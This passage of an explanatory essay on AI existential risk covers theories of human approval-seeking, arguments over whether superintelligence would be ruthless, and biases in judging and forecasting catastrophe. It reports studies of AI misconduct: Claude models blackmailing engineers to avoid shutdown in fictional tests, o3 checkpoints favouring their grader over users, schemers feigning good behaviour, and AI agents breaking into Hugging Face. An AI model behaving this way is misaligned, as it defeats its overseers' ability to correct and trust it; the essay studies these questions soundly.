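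Another reader complained that a concept that covers saving for a car could cover nearly anything, and could not see what it would predict that a rival theory would not. A test could compare people saving for something respectable with people saving secretly for something their friends would despise. If approval is the main motive, the secret savers should give up much more often, even when they want the thing just as badly. If they don't, a defender of the theory could still say that they imagine a more sympathetic audience, so the theory may be too easy to defend against contrary evidence.

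### How good is the evidence for the drive?

Some independent research supports the basic idea. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer, lead author of a 2018 study of pride, told Andrea Estrada of the University of California, Santa Barbara, that the feeling is "an internal reward" that draws people towards acts that make others value them. His co-author Leda Cosmides added that people cannot just act blindly and find out afterwards what brings approval. *Pride*, from the university's Center for Evolutionary Psychology, argues that because our ancestors' survival depended on how much their group valued them, they needed to weigh the direct benefit of an act against its social consequences. Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, argues that approval and disapproval have helped to spread norms since early in human history.

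None of this establishes the mechanism Byrnes proposed, and the psychology of pride could be right even if that mechanism is wrong. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposed a "compassion / spite circuit" that makes people care about the feelings of those they like and enjoy the suffering of those they hate, and he argued that the same circuit produces the wish for others' admiration. The circuit would need groups of neurons that register whether another person is a friend or an enemy. Byrnes wrote in the discussion under *Social drives 2*, the 2025 essay that sets out Approval Reward in detail, that to his knowledge nobody has identified these neurons. He suspects that they are among the hundreds of small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that researchers have yet to study.

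A reader of *Social drives 2* also found a gap in the psychology. The desire for approval can explain why people are honest, but it does not obviously explain why they punish liars. If nobody had yet learned to read punishment as a sign of valuing honesty, punishing a liar would win no approval, and the habit could never start. Byrnes answered with an example. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one, so Alice gets angry with Beth for making her evening worse. Everyone learns from scenes like this that anger at a person means the person has done something bad. Carol can then impress Doris, who loves honesty, by getting angry at a liar. The reader found this plausible, though Byrnes admitted he had not worked out how Alice's brain comes to treat Beth as an enemy.

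People might instead learn to seek approval because it is useful. One reader of the December essay suggested that asking what the community would approve of is a sensible shortcut in an unpredictable world, and that a clever AI might discover it too. Byrnes thinks the human drive is innate because it appears early in life, varies from person to person, and persists even when someone knows that the other person's opinion has no practical consequences. He doubts that an AI would keep the shortcut. He used to follow a rule of wearing boots in snow, but now that he understands the reason for it, he sometimes leaves them at home. An AI that understood why approval was useful could likewise ignore it when it wasn't useful.

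The claim that this drive for approval produces our intuitions about AI has the least evidence. People might expect machines to be gentle because the chatbots they use are gentle, which may be a good inference. Another reader proposed that, because human appetites fade once satisfied, people might doubt that an AI would pursue a goal without limit. Byrnes agreed that he could write a sequel on intuitions unrelated to approval, such as the idea that AIs will be lazy or that they are only tools. One reader reported that nothing in the pessimists' view had ever seemed alien. The obvious experiment would measure how much people care about approval and how plausible they find a ruthless AI. If Byrnes is right, those who care least about approval should find a ruthless AI most plausible.

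### What language models learn from people and from training

Language models are the main difficulty for the premise that future AI will lack the drive for approval. *Foom & Doom 2* explains why they resemble people. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model's prediction of the next piece of text serves directly as its output. People copy each other less directly. Someone may take up skateboarding after seeing a person she admires do it, but seeing a person she despises do it makes her less likely to. A pretrained language model copies without needing to want to, so it picks up the habits of people who care about approval along with everything else in their writing.

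Byrnes attributes about 99% of what language models can do to this imitation, and illustrates this with partly invented numbers. In the example, a model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing some difficult proof before training. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback raises it to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of the about 49.5 factors of ten gained. The same figures can also be used to emphasize the later training, since raising the success rate from 0.1% to 30% turns a mostly useless model into a useful one.

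Byrnes also worries about the later stages of training. Human raters who reward kind behaviour cannot tell a kind model from one that will stay kind only until it benefits from betraying people, so they reinforce both. Training that rewards success by any means then favours the model that cheats. In the December essay he took no side on whether language models would keep their approval-like habits as they grew more powerful. "Who's right? Beats me," he wrote, explaining that he does not expect language models to reach human-level general intelligence anyway.

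In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In this they resemble the robot with the secret button, which learns to satisfy whoever gives the reward, and the result fits Byrnes's fear that reinforcement pulls a model away from ordinary human motives. The run included no safety training, so the result does not establish how a finished commercial model would behave.

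*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, found that training can also improve a model's conduct in situations unlike those it trained on. Older Claude models, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. Training on good responses cut the blackmail rate in one test from 22% to 15%, and including the ethical reasoning behind the responses cut it to 3%. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas brought its misbehaviour on a test close to zero, and about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this training were as effective as 85 million tokens of cases like the test. Training on cases like the test did not improve results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail to pretraining rather than faulty rewards, which complicates the idea that imitating people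 makes a model safe, since people also write about blackmail. The results are encouraging, but a fictional dilemma cannot show what a model would do if it could really get away with taking control.

The 2026 essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can fairly easily bring out a "helpful" or "harmless" character in a language model, because human writing already contains such characters. But it argues that relying on this method for superintelligence is risky, because the theory behind it does not fully explain how even current AI behaves.

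### Would an AI without the drive be ruthless?

The reader who replied most angrily to the December essay objected to treating ruthlessness as normal and kindness as the thing to explain. The reader argued that humans, the only known example of human-level general intelligence, are deeply social. Skill at understanding people may be linked to caring about them, so an AI able to manipulate everyone might also acquire some empathy. Byrnes answered that about 1% of people are more or less sociopathic, and that the rest can switch compassion off. Torturers, for example, understand very well that their victims have feelings. These examples show that people can understand others without caring about them, but not whether training would usually produce an AI that does both.

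Byrnes expanded the answer in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Random actions never build a company or found a science, so an AI that does such things must have some way of finding the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two methods work in practice, imitating people and consequentialist planning, and that only imitation brings human decency with it. But imitation cannot go far beyond what people have already written. He argues that language models will either become superintelligent by planning or remain imitators, in which case somebody will eventually reach superintelligence by another route that uses planning. In either case, he expects the superintelligence to be ruthless, and everyone then to die, unless researchers invent a way to prevent the ruthlessness. This goes well beyond the December essay, which had only identified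 a question.

The discussion that followed centred on a thought experiment in which Byrnes imagined sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years, then opening it to see whether they had built a new science. He thinks today's models would fail, and that models that succeeded would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep. Those choices would have to depend on what worked, and over the centuries their influence would outweigh whatever the models had learned from human text. A commenter pointed out that humans in the same world would also keep what worked, and would still have their social instincts at the end. If an AI could imitate how people learn, and not only what they have written, it might keep those instincts too. Byrnes replied that models can imitate a person before and after a month of study, but not the process of learning in between. His reply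 describes a limit of current systems, but it doesn't rule out a later one that learns as people do and stays decent.

Other critics doubt that anyone needs to build a ruthless planner. A reader of the December essay argued that engineers can design capable systems that do not maximise anything, for example by splitting work among many narrow components with little information and limited access. The reader added that companies would want such designs because customers dislike unpredictable products. Byrnes replied with the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games. He said the only known methods for building a superhuman Go player produce a single-minded maximiser, and the same may turn out to be true of systems that run innovative companies. He also said a scheming system would behave well until it could act irreversibly, so good sales would not prove it safe.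 AlphaZero is a limited precedent, though, because its relentlessness, like Deep Blue's, is confined to board games.

### How human-like safe motives need to be

Shortly before he joined Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book that an AI might be safe even if its motives turn out to be nothing like ours. He accepts that current methods may produce AIs with strange motives, and that a superintelligence pursuing even slightly wrong long-term goals with all its strength would leave a world of little value to humans. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, which leaves much more room for error than trying to build one fit to run the universe.

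Carlsmith thinks the most important factor here is whether the AI refuses certain actions. An honest person who is asked to lie refuses, even if refusing now will lead her to tell five lies later. An AI could refuse to escape or to resist shutdown in the same way, even if its reasons were not human ones. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but are often reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those they were trained on.

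This weakens the inference from "lacks Approval Reward" to "ruthless". Concern for approval makes most people recoil from theft, but some other learned aversion might deter a machine in the same way. Carlsmith also questions how much follows from instrumental convergence. An AI may have some reason to seek power and still decide against it because it dislikes the available methods, fears the consequences of failure, or is fairly content with its other options. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI, so even the slightest ambition would be enough to motivate it. That may hold for a vastly superior AI, but it is less likely for the intermediate systems he cares most about, which people could still watch and restrict.

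Carlsmith does not claim to have solved the problem. People will want some AIs to pursue goals over years, such as making money without breaking the law, and a capable planner will look for ways around whatever it has learned to refuse. For example, an AI that won't lie may find a harmful plan that involves no lying. The stranger an AI's motives, the harder it is to predict which plans it will reject, and developers may get only one chance to find out. Carlsmith calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down chances to seize power, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

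He is somewhat reassured by how well today's models carry good behaviour into new situations. Byrnes would answer that they do so because they imitate people, and that more powerful systems will not. It would help to know whether a model's refusals survive as developers rely less on human text and more on rewarding success, because further tests of polite chatbots cannot settle this disagreement.

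## Using past experience to judge an event that has never happened

People usually judge how likely something is from cases they know about, which works well for rain and traffic jams. AI has never killed everyone, so people judging that risk have to use something else, such as the news, smaller accidents, their own experience with chatbots, films, or the speed of past progress. All of these can mislead, though not always in the same direction.

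### Causes of death and the news

Tversky and Kahneman called the shortcut behind the letter R puzzle, judging by ease of recall, the availability heuristic. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for its effects on judgements of real dangers. They gave people a list of 41 causes of death and asked how many Americans died of each in a year. To give one group of 40 a sense of scale, they told them that car accidents killed about 50,000. Some of that group's average estimates were far from the official figures. (The averages are geometric means, which a few enormous guesses cannot dominate.)

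| Cause of death | Deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 |

People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Smallpox had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, yet the group's estimate was 88 deaths a year. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that people may recall roughly the same number of examples of everything, which would push all their estimates towards the middle.

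Dramatic causes also received higher estimates than quiet ones that killed similar numbers. The group underestimated deaths from both homicide and diabetes, by a factor of about two for homicide and eighteen for diabetes. So the familiar claim that people overestimate murder is true here only relative to other causes. The researchers then explained the likely sources of error to new participants and told them to avoid being swayed by publicity or vivid memories, but these participants' estimates were no better.

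Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic then checked whether newspapers made the same errors. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe the results for two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the newspapers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. The correlation between the deaths people estimated and the deaths the newspapers reported was about 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. With the true number of deaths held constant, it was 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. So when two causes killed equally many people, the one with more coverage usually seemed more common. Slovic and colleagues cautioned that readers' existing worries could also influence what editors print.

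Newspapers still over-report dramatic deaths. According to Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025), heart disease causes 29% of American deaths but gets 4.1% of the New York Times's coverage of death, while terrorism gets 18%. Readers may be better at allowing for this than the early research suggested. Pachur's *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the 1970s Americans' estimates were skewed the same way. The combined data favoured there being no such skew by about seven to one. People's estimates were much more closely related to the deaths they could remember among friends, relatives and acquaintances than to media coverage. The later studies had only 45 and 85 participants, and estimating deaths is different from feeling afraid,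 but the result weakens the common belief that people absorb the proportions of the news.

Relying on past experience makes the effect of AI headlines harder to predict. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that people who see many headlines about existential risk from AI may come to believe in it regardless of the evidence. If people instead judge the risk by what has happened to people they know, the headlines may have little effect, because nobody knows anyone who has died in an AI takeover. The absence of such deaths could make a real danger seem remote, but it would also be expected if there were no danger.

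### The worst flood anyone remembers

Research on floods comes closer to the problem, because a river can rise higher than anyone has seen. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates described people on flood plains as "very much prisoners of their experience". They worried about losses up to the size of recent floods and had trouble imagining anything larger. Slovic and colleagues report that people similarly rush to buy insurance after an earthquake, then gradually stop as their memories fade.

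Yudkowsky argues that people who have lived through small hazards tend to treat the worst they have seen as the worst that can happen, rather than inferring that larger hazards are possible. Protection against small hazards can make this worse. Once a dam or levee (an embankment that holds back a river) has stopped the regular floods, people build on the land it protects, and the rare flood that gets through destroys much more.

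There is some evidence of this building boom. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, used records of thousands of American levees and about 70 years of land use. After a levee was built, development sped up more on the protected land than in the surrounding county, though later laws may have reversed the effect. This fits the idea of a false sense of security. But levees do make land safer from ordinary floods, so some of the people who moved in may have judged the risk correctly and accepted it.

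*The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compared 45 pairs of floods or droughts that struck the same place, on average 16 years apart. Risk management had improved by the second event in 71% of the pairs. In seven pairs the second event was much more severe than the first, and almost all of these second events did more harm despite the improvements. In the Swedish city of Malmö, a flood in 2014 caused about €66 million of damage, compared with €6 million for one a few years earlier. Kreibich and colleagues partly blame people's reliance on what they have experienced. They also point out that sewers, levees and reservoirs work only up to their design limits, so a flood beyond those limits would do harm even if people judged the risk perfectly.

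AI has already caused small incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents, and people could easily treat the worst of these as the worst possible, as they do with floods. But AI risk differs from flood risk in two ways. First, hydrologists can use rainfall records and the physics of rivers to estimate a flood that comes once in 300 years, and so can show residents that their imagined maximum is too low. No comparable record exists for AI, and someone who imagines a low maximum might be right. Second, people can improve their defences after a flood, but not after human extinction. Barcelona spent about €136 million on its drains and other defences after a flood in 1995, and heavier rain in 2018 did about a tenth of the damage.

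Humanity may have come near extinction once. Yudkowsky mentions the eruption of the Toba volcano about 75,000 years ago, which by some genetic estimates left only a few thousand people alive. Later archaeological finds, however, suggest that some communities came through it well. Either way, it happened long before writing, so no one remembers it.

### Dangers missing from the list

People have trouble allowing for possibilities that nobody has shown them. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which students looked at a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was the cause. One group saw the full diagram, and another saw a version that left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The second group should have moved all those cases into the category "all other problems", raising it from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional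 mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly.

Van Erven complained that the survey of AI researchers asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Asking for a mechanism is a fair way to ask for evidence, but people who can think of only a few ways AI could kill everyone will probably give too little weight to the ways they have not thought of. Pessimists may make the same error about ways of preventing a disaster.

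### Learning from use and learning from warnings

People who learn about a risk from experience make different choices from people who read the odds. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered students choices between simple gambles. In one, they could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, losing 3.2 points on average. Among students who read these odds, 64% took the certain loss. Others weren't told the odds, but could press buttons to draw as many sample outcomes as they liked before choosing. Only 28% of them took the certain loss.

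Much of the difference comes from small samples. The students typically drew about 15 times, so perhaps seven times from the risky option. If a loss has a 10% chance of occurring on each draw, the chance of not seeing it in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or 48%, and students who never saw the loss had no reason to fear it. Wulff and colleagues reviewed more than 70,000 such choices in 2018 and found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference, though some of it remained even when people had seen outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. People who read the odds often make the opposite error and give small probabilities too much weight, which is one explanation for why they buy lottery tickets.

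AI users learn about risk from both experience and description. Their experience comes from conversations with chatbots, nearly all of which end harmlessly. If a product had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing serious damage each time, a person who used it a thousand times would have a 90% chance of never seeing any. When the same person reads Hubinger's description of the chance of extinction as above 10%, they may give that figure too much weight if they accept it. The experiments with gambles do not establish which influence is stronger when people have both.

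Conversations with today's chatbots are also a poor sample because, however many there are, none can include a takeover by a system that nobody has built yet. A student who kept pressing the button, by contrast, would eventually have drawn the large loss. Harmless use is good evidence about the current product, but it is evidence about a future system only to the extent that the two are alike. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how alike they will be.

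### Films in place of memories

When people have no real cases to recall, they can still recall films. Slovic and colleagues thought a vivid film such as *Jaws* or *The China Syndrome* could seriously distort how people judge risks. *The China Syndrome* is about an accident at a nuclear power station, and twelve days after it opened in 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A film can happen to depict a real danger, but this one was not evidence of that danger, because its writers could have invented the accident even if reactors never failed.

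The obvious example for AI is *The Terminator*, in which a military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends humanoid robots after the survivors, who fight back and win. The film may lead people to overestimate the danger of AI, because a robot with a gun is easy to picture. It may also lead them to underestimate the danger, because a story needs survivors and a contest that either side could win, so films rarely show a machine so capable that the struggle is over before most people notice it. Skynet also behaves like a human enemy. A viewer who sees that real chatbots bear no grudges may conclude that there is nothing to worry about, even though the argument for the danger does not depend on grudges. Some people may dismiss the subject because it reminds them of a film.

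Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, questioned British audiences about *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film in which the climate collapses within days. People who had seen it were more concerned about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events. They had trouble separating the science from the drama, and may have discounted the science along with the drama.

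Whether films about AI do the same is an open question. Roy-Stang and Davies propose asking people where they first and most recently heard of advanced AI, and how positive or negative each occasion was. They would then check whether those two occasions predict people's present views better than the ones in between. The results would need careful interpretation, since people who already fear AI may choose different films.

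### Growth that outruns intuition

People who have no past disaster to go by can still extrapolate from how fast AI is improving. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Wagenaar and Sagaria, 1975) showed how badly people extrapolate when a quantity grows by a constant factor. In one example, an index of pollution stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. It multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so after five more years it reaches about 22,000. In tasks like this, two-thirds of the participants often gave less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them did not improve their answers.

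The error, known as exponential growth bias, also affects judgements of real dangers. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic thought the virus was spreading at a roughly constant rate, with similar numbers of new cases each day. Correcting this misperception increased their support for social distancing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure of AI progress that has grown in this way. METR times how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A revision in January 2026 put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months.

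Suppose a model can do one-hour tasks today, and the best model one doubling time ago could do half-hour tasks. For each later period of the same length, someone who extrapolates linearly will add half an hour, while someone who expects the doubling to continue will multiply by two.

| Doubling time | Straight line, after two years | Continued doubling, after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.7 hours | 11 hours |
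| 4.3 months | 3.8 hours | 48 hours |

At the faster rate, the straight-line forecast is a model that can do half a day's work, and the doubling forecast is one that can do more than a normal working week's. Results so far have been closer to the doubling forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could manage tasks of about an hour. Nine months later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could manage tasks of nearly five hours, with a wide margin of error. A straight line based on the seven-month trend would have given 1.6 hours, and even doubling every seven months would have given 2.4.

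This measures skill at well-defined tasks with checkable results and does not directly measure danger. A model that fails half the time may also be useless for work in which a single mistake is serious. The bias matters mainly for timing, because people who expect straight-line progress will think they have many years to prepare for systems that could arrive much sooner.

### How forecasts from 2021 and 2022 turned out

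Specialists who knew about exponential growth also underestimated AI progress. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts he had commissioned, which predicted the best AI scores on four tests the following June. The forecasters expected 13% on a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, and the score was 50%. They expected 57% on multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects, and the score was 68%. They were nearly right about recognising actions in videos. Progress was slower than they expected only on recognising images altered to fool the system.

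From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and 89 experts, among other things, how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) puts AI's success at the Olympiad more than a decade ahead of what forecasters had predicted in 2021. Even Yudkowsky, who expected fast progress, had given only a little over 16% for 2025 in a public bet with Christiano, who gave 8%.

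Most of these forecasts missed in the same direction, as biased forecasts would. A single miss would prove little, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. According to one participant in the tournament, many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments with AI. They were reasoning from decades of such disappointments, and this time past experience misled them.

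Underestimating how quickly AI will progress in the near term is different from underestimating the harm it will do to people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later checked the short-term predictions and found no link between their accuracy and how likely the forecasters thought extinction was. The forecasts do suggest, however, that AI's current limits have been a poor guide to what it will be able to do three years later.

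### The case for trusting the past

People who ignored past experience have often done worse. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, which did not happen. Slovic and colleagues describe how scientists in the 1970s drew attention to the remote chance of genetic engineering releasing a dangerous new organism. More frightening scenarios got more publicity, and many people forgot that the danger was hypothetical. The epidemics they feared never came. Someone who dismissed every prediction of the end of the world would have been right every time so far.

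Fast growth also comes to an end. Aircraft went from the speed of a bicycle to nearly the speed of sound in about fifty years, but airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. The length of tasks that AI can complete could stop doubling too, if companies run short of money, electricity or useful training data. Wagenaar and Sagaria knew the right answer in their experiment because they had made up the series, but nobody can be sure that AI progress will follow METR's trend.

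*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest defence of reasoning from earlier technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and change how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes could kill people, because regulators and customers there demand proof of safety.

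If they are right, the Olympiad result changes little. Test scores can rise quickly while AI's influence on the world grows slowly, which would leave time to find and fix faults. They also argue that intelligence is not the same as power. An AI gets power when people give it access to money, machines or computer networks, and people can limit that access, monitor it and take it back.

This argument is strong when applied to jobs and economic growth, where an employer has to decide to use the system. It is weaker against the fear of losing control, because a misaligned AI would not need to wait for anyone to adopt it. Nobody at Hugging Face, for example, had chosen to let OpenAI's agents into its computers. Defenders will have AI too, though. The history of electricity cannot settle the question, because it includes no case of a machine trying to get around the people who installed it. Narayanan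 and Kapoor would answer that the pessimists still have to show that an AI will do so on a dangerous scale.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

Humanity's long record of survival is limited as evidence of safety, because historians can never find their own species' extinction in the record, however dangerous the past was. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with an intelligent species that has a 50% chance of dying out every century. After ten centuries, only about one species will be left. Its historians will look back on a thousand years without an extinction, just as they would on a very safe planet. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this kind of blind spot an "anthropic shadow".

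Survival is still some evidence that the risk is low. Suppose half of all inhabited planets carry a 50% risk of extinction per century and the other half carry a 1% risk. After ten centuries, about 0.1% of the species on the dangerous planets are still alive, compared with 90% of those on the safe ones. A surviving species that did not know which kind of planet it lived on would have good reason to think it was a safe one. The philosopher John Leslie gave a similar example, in which fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner would not have been alive to notice if they had killed him, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about how far this reasoning holds when the observers would otherwise never have existed.

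In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated the risk of extinction from natural causes using the roughly 200,000 years our species has survived. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of killing everyone each year, the odds of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. They concluded that the risk is almost certainly lower, and tested whether the estimate could be misleading because only survivors can make it. Survivors also have evidence that does not depend on their own survival, such as craters on the Moon and the fossils of other species.

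All of this concerns asteroids, volcanoes and other hazards that were present throughout those 200,000 years. The record for nuclear weapons covers about eighty years, and the record for AI covers only a few years of systems that people could still switch off.

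## How people estimate and report the probability of catastrophe

People who debate AI risk often quote a "p(doom)", an informal term for their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The number a person gives can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The clearest evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasters underestimated AI's chances at the Mathematical Olympiad.

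### Experts, superforecasters and the public

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with the economist who led the tournament. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams. The organisers next merged the two kinds of team, and finally showed each team what the others had forecast. Participants gave written reasons throughout, and the organisers paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

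The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. These are the median estimates for 2100:

| Group | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% (AI experts only) |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public | 5% | 2% |

AI experts also gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, compared with about 2% among superforecasters. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. The groups disagreed about AI, which, unlike natural causes, has no long record to consult.

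Individual estimates differed much more than the medians did. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that in four months of argument, neither AI experts nor superforecasters materially moved the other side. The experts' median estimate did fall from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so part of the fall may reflect who stayed.

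It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has come to treat AI as a leading threat, so the experts may have been worried about AI before the tournament began. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, and many knew little about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

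### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

The public's answers fell between those of the two specialist groups, and Karger first thought that the organisers could have just asked random people on the internet. The organisers then asked people from the same sample again, but first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of human extinction.

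The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. In a world of eight billion people, the first AI estimate implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. A government that believed the first estimate should treat AI as an emergency, while one that believed the second could reasonably consider lightning a greater concern.

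One explanation is anchoring, the effect of a number on an estimate made just after seeing it. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, a high spin led people to give higher estimates of the percentage of United Nations members that are African. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number in front of them and adjust it, but stop too soon. On this account, people who start at 65% end up with higher estimates than people who start at 10% because each group stops at the first figure that seems plausible. Even absurd anchors can affect estimates. Yudkowsky describes a study by Strack and Mussweiler in which asking about the year 1215 shifted people's estimates of when Einstein first visited the United States.

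The examples of rare events may have lowered the public's answers in the same way. When the organisers removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list.

The percentage scale may also have pushed the first answers up. People who want to say "very unlikely" will probably write 1% or 5%, since smaller numbers look odd. To express 1 in 15 million, they would have to write 0.0000067%. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked how likely AI was to cause extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, then answered about 15%.

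A third possibility, compatible with the other two, is that most people had no probability in mind, only a vague sense that extinction was unlikely, and turned it into whatever number the form made easy. Karger suggests that those who picked the lowest number on the list may have been badly calibrated, or may have been trying to say that the risk was very low. Anchors and scales could explain which numbers people gave, but neither should shift the answer of someone with a settled belief by a factor of 750,000.

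The organisers changed the examples and the answer format together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader proposed a test to separate the two effects. One group would see the rare examples written as percentages, and another would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as the roll of a die. The first group should give very low probabilities if the examples had the larger effect, and the second group should if the format did.

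The smaller answers were not necessarily better. Examples can help when the true figure is known. Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million, then raised it to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. But the experts and superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone at roughly 1 in 25,000. If that estimate is even close, 1 in 15 million is several hundred times too low for all causes combined. No similar check supports the answer of 5%.

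### What this means for a quoted p(doom)

At the time of the interview, the organisers had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A sceptical reader replied that the effect could be much smaller than on the public and still be enormous. A thousandfold drop, for instance, would take the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. The tournament's participants also had anchors, because their briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%.

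People's comparisons between risks may be more stable than their absolute estimates. The public's median estimate for AI was 40% of its median for all causes when the organisers asked for percentages, and 50% when they asked for odds. So people seem to have had some idea of how AI ranked among the dangers, even though they had almost none of its absolute size. Such comparisons could help someone decide how to divide a fixed budget among risks, but not how large the budget should be.

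Quoted figures also often differ in what they measure. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% risk of extinction within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. He could consistently give a much lower figure for a world with strict regulation. Irving's figure of about 50% had no date. Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers a decade, but the CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), omits the time frame.

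### Overconfidence

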